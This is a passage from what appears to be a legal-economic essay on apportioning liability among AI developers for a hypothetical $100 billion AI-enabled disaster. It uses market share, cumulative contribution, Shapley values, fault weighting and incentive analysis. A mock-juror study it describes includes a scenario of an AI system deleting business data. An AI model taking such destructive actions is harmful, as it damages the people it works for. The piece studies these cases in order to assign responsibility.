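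The US Constitution sets some limits on such statutes, but they are not very clear. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress charge coal companies for lung disease in miners who had left the industry before the law existed. The Court considered this a rational way to spread the cost to companies that had profited from the miners' work. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court blocked a charge for retired miners' health care under a 1992 law. The company charged had moved its coal operations to a subsidiary in 1965. Four justices thought the law took the company's property without compensation, and a fifth thought it violated due process.

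The outcome in *Eastern Enterprises* depended largely on the gap of almost three decades and the size of a bill that the company could not have expected. A three-year gap between A's first paper and the damage looks much easier to defend, but a $60 billion bill for a lawful publication does not. Courts also presume that a statute applies only to future conduct unless it clearly provides otherwise, so a legislature that wants to count earlier years must write that into the law.

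Changing a filing deadline raises fewer problems. New York's filing period had begun when a person was exposed to a toxic substance, so many women lost their right to sue before they knew they were ill. In 1986 the legislature gave them one more year to bring DES claims. The companies challenged this in *Hymowitz*, and Wachtler upheld it because it corrected a serious injustice to people who could not have sued in time.

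Retroactive protection for companies can also fail. Wisconsin's limits on risk contribution originally covered claims filed from February 2011, but the legislature later applied them to claims "whenever filed or accrued". In *Gibson v. American Cyanamid* (2014), a federal appeals court held that, under the state constitution, the statute could not extinguish a poisoned child's existing claim. If a legislature adopts a generous cut-off date for AI developers after a disaster, the date may therefore protect them only from later claims.

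The simplest way to give companies notice is to count only contributions made once the law is in effect. But if a law had taken effect at the start of 2025, B would owe nothing, even though D built its model from B's weights, and E's share would rise to 28.6%. A legislature could partly address this by also counting weights that a company kept offering for download after the law took effect, since the company could have withdrawn them. B would then owe a share only if D downloaded the weights after that date.

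### Proof

Market share may not be easier to prove than contribution, even though companies record their sales, because the court must decide what to count. B's free downloads bring in no revenue, so B could have a far larger share if the court measures use instead of income. The court must also decide whether the market includes image generators, models that companies use only internally, and foreign services. California's DES cases suggest that lawyers could argue about what to count for years, even when every company sells the same drug.

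Under the climate laws, a regulator can estimate a company's emissions from the amount of coal, oil and gas it extracted. AI has no comparable measure of danger, since compute is a poor guide to what a distilled model can do.

Contribution scores would therefore be uncertain, especially for older work. Suppose experts agree about everything except A's 2023 methods, which they score anywhere from 20 to 80 points. A's share then ranges from 50% to 71.4%, a difference of $21.4 billion. If points halve each year, the range narrows to between 37.0% and 48.5%, a difference of about $11.5 billion, because discounting makes the result depend less on the evidence that is hardest to check.

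This is a practical reason for a discount even if old contributions do not lose value that quickly. But the discount moves part of the loss to E and D, whose contributions have not changed. A court could avoid charging E for A's uncertainty by excluding E before it calculates the shares.

### Companies that have left the market

If B had closed in 2025, it would have no market share in 2026, and the other companies' shares would rise. A would pay 55.6%, and D and E would pay 22.2% each. A market-share rule based on the year of the harm therefore always divides the whole loss among companies that still exist, although some may be unable to pay.

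Under a cumulative rule, B still owes $25 billion, but the victims may have nobody to collect it from. In *Hymowitz*, Wachtler accepted that some plaintiffs would therefore recover less than their full damages. He had refused to let companies escape liability because of lucky facts about their pills, and he thought it equally unfair to increase a company's liability because other companies were missing. Britain adopted much the same approach in *Barker* and abandoned it for mesothelioma within three months. A legislature that adopts it for AI should expect similar pressure to abandon it after a disaster.

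Some companies leave the market with plenty of money. If A had stopped selling AI models in 2025 to make computer chips, it would owe nothing under a market-share rule, however valuable it had become. A cumulative rule would still make A liable. It could also require payment from a company that had bought B and taken on its liabilities, or from an insurer whose policy covered B in 2024.

It is hard to know when old liability ends. Wisconsin's 25-year limit runs from a company's last sale, which gives the company a definite end date. Twenty-five years would be extremely long for AI, where a model can become obsolete in two. A shorter limit would make insurance easier to buy. It should run from when a company last offered the weights or access, since a company that is still distributing a model can still act to reduce the risk.

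### When E should pay

The court in the example knows that D's model did the damage and that E contributed nothing to it, so E owes nothing under ordinary tort law. Even *Hymowitz* would not change this, because Wachtler limited his rule to cases where nobody could identify the maker. Both main rows in the table are therefore wrong about E, and the court should exclude E before dividing the loss. By market share, A, B and D would then owe 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. Counting contributions equally, they would owe 66.7%, 27.8% and 5.6%, and with annual halving, 57.1%, 23.8% and 19.0%.

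A court could reasonably make E pay if nobody knew whether D's or E's model had done the damage, for example because the attacker had destroyed the evidence. The court could divide the loss between D and E according to how likely each one's model was to have been the source, much as in *Sindell*. If each had 20% of the market and attackers were equally likely to choose either model, each would owe half of the part of the loss assigned to the unidentified model. A and B might still owe something for having enabled D's model, but only in proportion to the chance that D's model was the source.

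E should be liable only if it was at fault or subject to strict liability, since Mosk justified *Sindell* by comparing an innocent plaintiff with negligent companies. E should also be able to escape liability by producing logs that show its model was not involved, as under *Sindell* but not *Hymowitz*. Unlike the DES makers, a company that runs its model online can be expected to have such records.

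E might also have to pay if D could not. Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that when a frontier AI company causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damages, the other frontier companies should pay the rest. He models this on the state funds that make insurance companies cover the obligations of an insolvent competitor. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from figures such as its compute, the number of weights in its models and its AI revenue.

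The inputs to Friedman's formula all measure a company's current position. He wants each company to have a reason to become safer and to watch its competitors, and no company can reduce the risk it created in 2023. His formula is therefore much closer to the market-share rule than to cumulative contribution, although a company with little revenue could still be risky because of its compute.

Suppose D can pay $10 billion and revenue is the only measure of risk. The others would divide the remaining $90 billion in proportion to their market shares, so A would pay $56.25 billion, B $11.25 billion and E $22.5 billion. Their payments would be closer to an insurance levy than to damages. Friedman suggests that the scheme could treat these payments as loans for the responsible company to repay over time.

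This gives a better reason for charging E than the table does. E would know in advance that it belonged to the scheme and could set aside money or buy insurance. But E would still pay twice as much as B, whose weights D had used. A legislature could make the scheme fairer by first collecting what A and B owed for their contributions, then charging E only for what remained unpaid.

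## Calculating each developer's share

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would divide a loss by causal contribution, but it gives no formula. Scores for progress at the frontier are a poor measure of danger. An expert can approximate each company's share more closely by estimating how likely the disaster would have been if some of the companies had contributed nothing.

In the $100 billion example, D released the harmful model after building it with A's methods and B's weights. Let v(S) be the chance of the harm if only the companies in group S had contributed. Suppose the expert arrives at these figures:

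- v = 0 for any group without D, because only D released the model
- v(D) = 10%
- v(A, D) = 30%
- v(B, D) = 40%
- v(A, B, D) = 100%, because the harm did happen

Adding E changes none of them. A's methods raise the chance by 20 percentage points if D lacks B's weights, and by 60 points if D has them. A's effect therefore has no single value, and each method of calculating shares handles this differently.

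### Removing one company at a time

A company's last-in effect is what it adds when all the others have already contributed, or equivalently how far the chance falls if it alone drops out:

- A: v(A, B, D) − v(B, D) = 100 − 40 = 60
- B: v(A, B, D) − v(A, D) = 100 − 30 = 70
- D: v(A, B, D) − v(A, B) = 100 − 0 = 100

These figures add up to 230, which is more than the whole loss, because the method counts the same danger once for each company it needed. Dividing each figure by 230 gives shares of 26.1% for A, 30.4% for B and 43.5% for D.

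The last-in effect is close to the but-for test, except that the test has a yes-or-no result. Without A, the harm still had a 40% chance of happening, so A was more likely than not a but-for cause. If v(B, D) were 60%, A would normally fail the test and owe nothing, although its last-in effect would still be 40 points. A legislature that wants to hold a company liable for a 40% chance of having been a but-for cause would have to write that into the law.

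### Adding companies in date order

The expert could instead start with no contributions and add them in the order they were made. A's 2023 methods, B's weights and A's 2025 methods each add nothing, because no harm is possible without D. D then adds all 100 points and pays the whole loss.

Almost any chain of developers would give this result, because the damage starts only after the last company releases its model. In reverse order, D adds 10 points, B adds 30 and A adds 60. Release dates do not measure what each developer contributed, yet counting in reverse instead of by date raises A's bill from zero to $60 billion.

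### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging a party's added effect over every possible order. Three companies can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, A, D | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, D, B | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| B, D, A | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| D, A, B | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| D, B, A | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 23.3 | 28.3 | 48.3 |

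A would pay $23.3 billion, B $28.3 billion and D $48.3 billion.

We can calculate the same shares without using these orders, some of which look absurd because D could not have released the model before A and B had done their work. D alone accounts for 10 points. A and D together add 20 more, B and D together add 30, and the remaining 40 needed all three. If we divide each part equally among the companies it needed, A gets 10 + 13.3, B gets 15 + 13.3, and D gets 10 + 10 + 15 + 13.3. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) explains that the two calculations always agree. Equal division of joint effects is therefore the assumption to debate.

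For company *i* among *n* companies, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − 1 − |S|)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that leaves out company *i*, and |S| is the number of companies in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. Only groups containing D add to A's share, which is 1/6 × (30 − 10) + 1/3 × (100 − 40) = 23.3.

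The Shapley value is the only rule that always meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole loss.
- **Symmetry:** two companies that add the same amount to every group pay the same.
- **Null player:** a company that adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
- **Linearity:** if a court combines two losses, each company's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

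In *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, Napel and Welter (2022) use similar conditions to divide compensation among companies that fixed prices together. They argue that it should not matter whether a court handles several damages separately or jointly.

Rules that look reasonable can fail these conditions. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, discuss a rule that starts with each developer's last-in effect and deducts the excess over 100% equally. For A, B and D the excess is 130 points, so each share falls by 43.3 points, leaving 16.7%, 26.7% and 56.7%. If the court also includes E, the deduction is 32.5 points each. E's last-in effect is zero, so its share would be −32.5% and the others would owe it $32.5 billion.

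### Why climate scientists get different shares

Climate negotiators faced the same problem in 1997, when Brazil proposed that industrialised countries cut their emissions in proportion to how much each had warmed the planet. In a presentation to the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC), Brazil argued that responsibility depends on the warming that emissions cause rather than on the emissions themselves. Enting's *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change* lists three questions that this approach leaves open: what to measure, which years to count, and how to divide effects that are not additive.

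Methane shows why it is hard to divide a joint effect between contributors. Its warming effect grows roughly with the square root of its concentration, so each extra tonne traps less heat than the one before. Suppose the natural level is 9 units and two countries add 8 each. The effect rises from √9 = 3 to √25 = 5, an increase of 2. Removing either country's emissions lowers the effect by 5 − √17, or 0.88, so shares calculated this way total only 1.75. Either country alone would have raised the effect by √17 − 3, or 1.12, so shares calculated that way total 2.25. The Shapley value averages the two figures and gives each country exactly 1.

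*Methane and the Warming Blame Game* (2025) found that removing one country at a time understates warming from methane by about 20% and leaves about 3% of total warming assigned to no country. An earlier study closed the gap by raising every country's share by the same percentage. But the shortfall is largest for countries that emit a lot of methane, such as New Zealand and Uruguay, so equal scaling still gives them too small a share. Scaling 230 points down to 100 has a similar defect, because the double counting did not affect A, B and D equally.

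In the AI example, the effects reinforce each other instead of overlapping. Jansma gives a similar climate example, using a model with 14 factors such as carbon dioxide and ozone. He counted only warming above 2°C, measured in degree-years (one degree above the limit for one year). The factors' separate effects added up to about 109 degree-years, but the factors together produced 141. The remaining 23% of the total arose only in combination, because several modest effects could together pass a limit that none of them passed alone. A model's hacking ability may behave in much the same way if it is harmless until it can defeat a hospital's defences.

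In climate attribution, the choice of method often matters less than other choices, such as the climate model and the gases included. Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, compared seven methods and found that the results typically differed by up to a few percent, while the other choices produced a range about five times as wide. They preferred two methods, including the marginal method, which calculates the effect of a small change in emissions and scales it up to a country's total emissions. The marginal method has no obvious equivalent for AI, since D either had B's weights or did not.

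A court should not expect such close agreement. In the four-company example, D's share runs from 43.5% to 100% depending on the method, even when everyone agrees on the facts. *Calculating historical contributions to climate change* calls the decision to include or ignore non-additive effects "a political choice". That is a good reason for a legislature to choose the formula before a disaster, while nobody knows which company it will favour.

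### If someone else would have published the method

If another group would have published A's method before D needed it, D would have had the method anyway, so v(D) rises to 30% and v(B, D) to 100%. A then adds nothing to any group and pays nothing. If B joins before D, D adds all 100 points. If D joins first, D adds 30 and B adds 70. Averaging the two orders gives B a 35% share and D a 65% share.

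B's liability rises by $6.7 billion because of research that B had no part in, so B has strong reason to dispute A's evidence. If the court instead finds a 50% chance that the method would have appeared in time, linearity lets it average the two results, which gives A 11.7%, B 31.7% and D 56.7%.

American courts sometimes reason similarly. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* (1932), a boy falling from a bridge grabbed wires that an electric company had negligently left exposed, and the current killed him. Ferey and Dehez explain that the court greatly reduced what the company owed because the fall would have badly injured or killed him anyway.

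A hypothetical replacement is different from an actual second contribution. Ferey and Dehez discuss the old puzzle of two fires that together destroy a house, when either would have been enough. Each fire's last-in effect is zero because the other would have destroyed the house anyway. Each fire-starter can therefore blame the other, but the Shapley value assigns each half the liability.

The same thing could happen if D had combined B's weights with equally good weights from a company F, when either set would have been enough. B and F would each have a last-in effect of zero, but under the Shapley value they still owe 8.3% each, while A owes 26.7% and D owes 56.7%. If the court first treats B and F as a single contributor, they owe 28.3% together, or 14.2% each. I think this is fairer to A and D, because their shares stay the same whether D used one set of weights or two.

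### The least and the most each company should owe

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, proposed two limits on any division of a loss. No group of wrongdoers should pay less than the damage it would have caused alone, or more than the damage its involvement added. In the four-company example, D must pay at least 10%, A at most 60% and B at most 70%.

The limits are wide, but they rule out some results of simpler formulas. With E excluded, dividing the loss by market share gives A 62.5%, which is above its maximum. Counting past contributions equally gives A 66.7% and D only 5.6%, which breaks two limits. Counting past contributions with annual halving satisfies all the limits. A court could use the limits as a check even if it prefers another formula.

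No division satisfies the limits in the two-fires case, because either fire alone would have caused the whole loss and so neither added to the loss the other would have caused. The limits work best when contributions reinforce each other, as they do in most of the AI cases considered here.

Their 2016 paper applies the theory to injuries that happen in sequence. Suppose the first wrongdoer causes damage *d*₁, the second makes it worse by *d*₂ and the third by *d*₃, and none of the later damage could have happened without the earlier wrongs. The Shapley value then gives:

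- first wrongdoer: *d*₁ + *d*₂/2 + *d*₃/3
- second wrongdoer: *d*₂/2 + *d*₃/3
- third wrongdoer: *d*₃/3

A developer does not pay for damage that was complete before it became involved. In an AI chain, the earlier developers' work usually causes no damage until the last company releases its model, so *d*₁ and *d*₂ are zero. If all three companies were necessary for the harm, each pays a third.

Ferey and Dehez find the same logic in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The English Court of Appeal put the damages at £53,945 for the fall and £112,008 for the amputation. It made the bank pay all the damages for the fall and 25% of those for the amputation, a total of £81,947. The hospital trust had to pay the remaining £84,006.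 Dividing the amputation damages equally would have cost the bank £28,002 more.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends the same two steps. The court first separates the parts of the loss that different people caused, then divides each part by responsibility. An AI disaster may not have separate parts. For example, an attack on a power grid either succeeds or fails. A court following the *Restatement* closely might therefore treat the $100 billion as one part and divide it by responsibility alone. Using probabilities goes further than the *Restatement*, although Ferey and Dehez suggest something similar for asbestos, using the expected damage from each group of companies. D's 10% chance corresponds to an expected loss of $10 billion.

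### Adjusting for fault

The Shapley value ignores how badly each developer behaved, which is the obvious objection to it. A might have published an ordinary research paper, while D deliberately removed every safeguard. *Methane and the Warming Blame Game* similarly notes that, for countries, causing warming is equivalent to being responsible for it only under strict liability or a similar principle.

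A weighted Shapley value divides each part of the danger in proportion to the fault of the companies it needed. Suppose a jury assigns 10% of the fault to A, 30% to B and 60% to D:

- D pays for the 10 points it would have caused alone.
- A and D divide their 20 points 1 to 6, so A gets 2.9 and D gets 17.1.
- B and D divide their 30 points 1 to 2, so B gets 10 and D gets 20.
- All three divide the last 40 points 1 to 3 to 6, so A gets 4, B gets 12 and D gets 24.

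A therefore pays 6.9%, B 22.0% and D 71.1%. D pays more than its 60% share of the fault because no part of the danger would have arisen without D. In this example, as in the sequential cases that Ferey and Dehez analyse, the weighted value always stays within the limits on what each company should owe.

The jury must judge fault separately from causation, or the calculation will count causation twice. In the United States, the *Restatement* tells jurors to consider the strength of the causal connection when they assign responsibility. A judge using a weighted formula would instead need to tell them to consider only matters such as carelessness, knowledge and intent.

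Hilbert would go further and base the shares on how much each party's intent shaped the harmful output. He argues that when someone later removes the safeguards, the developer's liability should fall and the deployer's or user's should rise. In the weighted formula, the jury would do this by assigning more fault to D and less to B. But intent cannot entirely replace the causal calculation, because a company with bad intentions may have contributed almost nothing.

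If A is exempt because it published ordinary research, its weight is zero. When B and D have equal weights, B's share is 35% and D's is 65%, the same as in the case where someone else would have published the method.

### Estimating chances that nobody can observe

A defendant will object that the figures for v are guesswork, and three of the four useful figures in the example are hypothetical, since only one version of events took place. Retraining D's model without A's methods or B's weights would show what abilities it would have had, but not whether D would still have released it or an attacker would still have succeeded.

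*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines v as the risk that a set of actions adds to a safe baseline. This is practical in a simulation because researchers can rerun it. Courts cannot rerun events, but they often answer hypothetical questions. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, a careless driver hits a guardrail, a defective latch lets the car door open, and a passenger is thrown out. The jury must decide how badly the passenger would have been hurt if the door had stayed shut.

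An expert should give ranges and carry them through to the shares. Suppose v(D) could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, v(A, D) from 20% to 50%, and v(B, D) from 30% to 60%. The Shapley value then gives:

- A: 13.3% to 30.8%
- B: 18.3% to 35.8%
- D: 43.3% to 58.3%

These ranges are wide, but averaging reduces the effect of errors. If the expert's estimate of v(B, D) is 30 points too high, A's share falls by only 10 points, and B's and D's each rise by 5. The court can also see which figure is most worth disputing.

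Rebuttable presumptions can deal with missing evidence. A court assumes something until a party proves otherwise. Hilbert supports a presumption that an AI system was defective if it caused a foreseeable type of harm, with the company then having to show that it took adequate care. A similar presumption could apply to shares. The court might begin by assuming that the harm needed every liable company, which makes the shares equal, and let each company prove a figure that lowers its own bill:

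| Evidence so far | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A proves that v(B, D) is 40% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| B also proves that v(A, D) is 30% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| A and B also prove that v(D) is 10% | 23.3% | 28.3% | 48.3% |

In an introduction to a reissue of Ferey and Dehez's paper, Bruno Deffains describes a French rule with the same fallback. Under that rule, liable parties who were not at fault contribute according to their causal role, or equally if that is impossible.

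Equal shares favour D if D has the training records but refuses to produce them. In that case the court should presume that D could have done everything alone and make D prove that A and B mattered. Equal shares are more suitable if the records disappeared through no fault of D's.

Hilbert notes that about 60% of awards from the US vaccine-injury fund come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund could likewise pay victims first and leave the developers to argue about their shares afterwards.

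### Long chains of developers

The number of possible groups grows from 16 with four companies to more than a million with 20. As a shortcut, Jansma describes averaging over a random sample of orders and reporting a margin of error. By his formula, 1,337 random orders are enough to put all 20 shares within 5 percentage points of their true values with 95% probability. But those orders could involve about 25,000 different groups, and the expert needs a value of v for each. This is feasible with a fast simulation, but not if each value requires retraining a large model.

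*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) gives a quick way to calculate Shapley-like weights when losses spread through a network. Its speed depends on the network's structure, so the method would help with a chain of AI models and methods only if the court already knew how each contribution led to the next.

Long chains dilute the later developer's share, which is a bigger problem. If nine earlier developers and D were all essential, each would pay 10%, however recklessly D behaved. The court could prevent this by setting a minimum share for the company that released the model. It could also treat the nine earlier developers as one contributor, which would give D 50% and each earlier developer about 5.6%.

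The shares also depend on how a court counts contributors. If it treats A's 2023 and 2025 methods as separate contributors, and neither was any use to D without the other, A's total share rises from 23.3% to 33.3%, while B's falls to 25.0% and D's to 41.7%. A's work is the same either way, so a court should count each company once, however many papers it published.

A legislature could also exempt earlier developers whose shares are below, say, 5%. The court would then recalculate the others' shares as if the exempt work had always been available. This would avoid many small claims, but if a model uses 30 minor contributions, their developers would pay nothing even though the contributions together may have mattered a great deal.

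### How mock jurors divide fault

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used mock jurors to test how ordinary people divide fault without a formula. Each of the 199 American participants judged two of four scenarios, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted business data. Participants first answered yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it had contributed to the harm and whether it could have prevented it, and then divided the fault by percentage.

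People were fairly good at ranking the parties by fault. When their own answers implied that one party was more to blame than another, they gave it at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the percentages at random. They were much less consistent about amounts. Two parties that received identical answers got shares within 10 points of each other ($10 billion in a $100 billion case) in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% after shuffling.

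This somewhat supports using a formula. Jurors could answer simple questions about each company's conduct, the court could convert their answers into fault weights on a fixed scale, and experts could estimate v. But the participants worked alone, and real jurors might become more consistent by discussing the case.

About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system itself in at least one scenario. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, the company deploying it took on less than the AI's full share, and the rest went to the user or the victim. Some of this shift would occur if the AI's share were simply divided in proportion to the other parties' original shares, but in 27% of cases the user or victim gained more than that. One participant who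 had given the AI 15% raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and lowered the deployer's from 40% to 30%. A judge should therefore explain at the start that only people and companies can be at fault.

The study's final stage suggests that jurors seldom invent fault to help a victim collect. After participants learned of a rule under which a small change in fault could decide who paid, they moved their fault percentages across the threshold in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. A few chose exactly 49% or 51%. A 5% exemption for earlier developers might tempt some jurors in the same way, but probably not many.

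None of the scenarios included an earlier developer. Nguyen and colleagues leave the division of liability between a model's developer and its deployer mainly to contracts, which companies can negotiate before or after the harm. That works when one company sells another access to its model, but D could have used A's published methods without dealing with A. Nguyen and colleagues also point to a Colorado law, in force from January 2027, that divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases about automated decisions. The split depends on their relative fault, so people must still judge the amounts, and the amounts were the less consistent part of the participants' answers.

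## What each rule encourages developers to do

A rule for dividing losses affects what developers do before any loss occurs. In the $100 billion example, if releasing its weights would not increase what company B might later owe, the rule gives B no reason to withhold them. Cooter and Porat (2004), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, explain that a charge makes a company more careful only if care would lower the charge. A charge the company cannot lower affects only whether it enters the business.

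The table compares the three rules on this basis. It assumes strict liability and a cumulative rule that scores progress at the frontier. The first row matters only where free-speech law lets a court hold the publisher liable.

| Decision | Current market share | Cumulative contribution | Causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method | Little effect, because shares depend on sales | Discourages work that advances the frontier, published or not | Discourages publishing a method that nobody else would soon have found |
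| Releasing weights | Little effect on a developer with few sales | Little effect, unless the score also counts wider access | Discourages being first, but not releasing what others already offer |
| Guarding outputs and weights | Rewards guarding in proportion to sales | Little reward, since a guarded advance still scores | Rewards guarding, because a blocked spillover adds nothing to the bill |
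| Keeping records | No reason to destroy evidence of descent | A reason to understate one's own advances | A reason for earlier developers to destroy evidence of descent |
| Copying instead of building | No effect, if sales are the same | Encourages copying, which scores nothing | Encourages copying, because the copier can pass on part of the bill |

### Sales and past advances

Under the market-share rule, A pays half of any loss because it has half of the market. Even if it keeps its methods away from a reckless developer, its share of a later disaster is still 50%. A saves half of any loss it prevents, but only because of its market share. B has 10% of the market, so it saves 10 cents for each dollar of loss it prevents, even if its weights are the most dangerous part of the chain. A research group with no sales pays no share of any loss, so it saves no money by preventing one.

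If B learned that criminals were building on its weights, it could also sell its business, because a company that has left the market owes nothing.

A cumulative rule prevents that escape, but a statute passed in 2026 cannot change what A did in 2023. It could still affect A's later decisions. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a bill it cannot pay may "gamble for resurrection", taking bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive because it has little left to lose.

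Counting only future contributions avoids this problem but makes advancing the frontier more expensive. Suppose E, which has 10 of the 100 points, could make another advance worth 10 points. Its share would rise from 10% to 20/110, or 18.2%. With a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, the advance would add about $82 million to E's expected liability, even if E guarded it perfectly. A competitor that waited and copied it would pay nothing extra. If the score also counted weakening safeguards and widening access, developers could limit their liability by avoiding these, without giving up research.

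### Charging too little and charging twice

The causal-share rule rewards precautions, since B owes nothing if D never gets B's weights. But when shares add up to the loss, B receives only part of the benefit of its care. B's weights raise the chance of harm by 70 percentage points, while its Shapley share is 28.3%. If B could have foreseen those chances, it would expect to pay about 40 cents for each dollar of loss it added.

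*Tortfest* (Dillbary 2013) illustrates what economists call dilution of liability with a gas supplier and a restaurant owner, either of whom could prevent $100 of harm to a customer. The supplier would need a $60 detector and the owner a $70 fire extinguisher. If they split the loss equally, each expects to pay $50, so neither buys anything.

Charging each developer for the whole loss restores the reason to take care but can stop useful work. Suppose Birch is considering selling answers to Elm as training data, and each company would gain $7 million. Without precautions, the expected loss to victims is $12 million. Each company can spend $2 million on precautions that reduce this loss by $3 million. If both do, the expected loss falls to $6 million, and the deal is worth $14 million − $6 million − $4 million = $4 million to society. But if each company is charged for the whole $6 million,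 each expects to lose $1 million after paying for its precautions, so neither has a financial reason to agree to the deal.

| What each company owes | Effect of a $2 million precaution on its own bill | Result | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the loss | Saves $1.5 million | They make the deal without precautions | $2 million |
| The whole loss | Saves $3 million | No deal, because each would pay $8 million to gain $7 million | None |
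| A share only if it was careless | Saves at least $3 million | They make the deal with both precautions | $4 million |

Negligence works best here because a careful company owes nothing, though the victims then bear the remaining $6 million. Dilution is therefore a worse problem under a strict liability law such as the ARCH Act.

Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect their loss only once. But if Birch expects Elm to be bankrupt, it must plan to pay the whole loss. Even after taking its own precaution, Birch would face $9 million in expected liability and $2 million in costs, so it would refuse the deal.

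A contract can solve the dilution problem when the two companies know each other. If they split the loss equally, taking both precautions would cost them $4 million together and save them $6 million, so they have good reason to agree to take both. Birch can't make such an agreement with a company that distils its model through false accounts.

Cooter and Porat suggest another solution for groups of polluters. Each polluter would pay for all the pollution above an efficient target, plus a fixed charge for taking part. This gives every polluter a full incentive to take care without charging each one for the whole harm. An agency can measure the pollution in a river and compare it with a target, but it cannot do the same for a disaster that may happen once or never.

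### Releasing weights early or late

A causal-share rule that accounts for replacements encourages developers to wait for someone else to release first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes tests OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a frontier closed model on practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. If an attacker had used any one of the three, its developer could have argued that the other two were available.

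The but-for test would excuse each of the three developers because the harm would have occurred without that developer's contribution. It excuses each fire-starter in the two-fires case for the same reason, a problem that *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* also discusses. Each developer therefore has little reason to hold back.

Waiting may still be useful. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open models as catching up with closed ones in only a few months, and defenders could use that time to repair their systems. However, a developer with little money or little fear of American courts would probably release first.

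Dillbary argues that weak incentives are sometimes desirable. In one of his examples, three campers must each spend $40 to stop their fires from merging and destroying a $90 cabin. Each expects to pay only $30 if the cabin is destroyed, so none of them spends the $40. This is the better outcome, because saving the $90 cabin would cost $120 in total. Interchangeable weights present a similar problem, because every developer must withhold them to prevent an attack. But the example supports release only if withholding the weights would do more harm than the attacks, which is doubtful for a model that could help cause a pandemic.

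The ARCH Act's five-year limit on liability for open weights would hardly reduce a developer's expected bill if a model's danger halves each year, because about 97% of the danger falls within the first five years. If the danger lasts ten years at a constant level, the limit would halve the bill. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that later improvements can give a released model abilities well beyond those found in its first safety tests. The limit would therefore most help developers whose early tests revealed little about a model's later danger.

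The Future of Life Institute counts the five years from the release date, so waiting to release a model does not shorten the period. A developer could gain by releasing a model before anyone knows how to exploit it. If courts read the clause as a limit, a company with an old private model might also publish the weights just to start the five-year period.

If a repaired model counts as a new release, a developer that fixes a safeguard in the fourth year could face five more years of liability, so it might prefer to leave the flaw alone. A legislature could avoid this by providing that safety repairs do not restart the liability period.

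### Hiding the evidence

Under causal shares, an earlier developer pays only if someone can prove that the later system derives from its work, so it has a reason to destroy the evidence. Suppose Birch would owe $12 million if the hospitals could prove that Elm had distilled Birch's model. If deleting its logs reduces the chance of proof from 90% to 30%, Birch's expected payment after an attack falls from $10.8 million to $3.6 million. A safeguard that made the attack two-thirds less likely would reduce Birch's expected liability just as much, but would probably cost far more. Birch also has less reason to watermark its answers, although it may still want watermarks to catch customers who break its terms.

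Once the hospitals have sued Elm, it has the opposite interest, because proving that its model came from other companies' work lets it shift part of the damages to them. In the four-company example, D owes 48.3% of the loss, but it would have owed all of it if it had built the model alone. This smaller share rewards copying. A legislature could reduce the reward by barring a company that distilled a model without permission from claiming contribution from that model's developer.

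Market share has a clear advantage here, since evidence of descent would not change anyone's share.

Ramakrishnan points out that requiring victims to prove causation can also reward open release, the riskier form, because an attack is harder to trace to downloaded weights than to a logged online service. Suppose an online service has a 1% chance of enabling a $100 million attack, and its logs would identify the model 90% of the time. The developer's expected liability is $900,000. If open release doubles the chance of an attack but victims can identify the model only 20% of the time, expected liability falls to $400,000.

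He thinks strict liability makes this worse. Under negligence, a developer that chooses the riskier release without good reason is more likely to lose in front of a jury, which partly offsets the advantage of being hard to trace. This helps only if the victims can get the developer before a jury, and even a lenient court would want some reason to suspect that particular model.

European law deals with some forms of concealment. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, claimants can request relevant evidence from the manufacturer, according to the European Parliament's summary. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* says courts will presume that a product is defective if the defendant refuses to disclose this evidence. Product Law Perspective (2026) describes another presumption, of a defect or a causal link, for claimants who face excessive difficulties because of technical complexity but can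 show that the defect or link is likely.

These presumptions would help against a company that withheld its logs, but less against one that had never kept any. A legislature would also need to require developers to create records, and could let courts presume descent when a developer had failed to do so. A five-year duty to keep records would be too short, because the ARCH Act gives victims six years to sue after they discover an injury. Someone who was injured five years after the release and discovered it immediately could sue as late as 11 years after the release.

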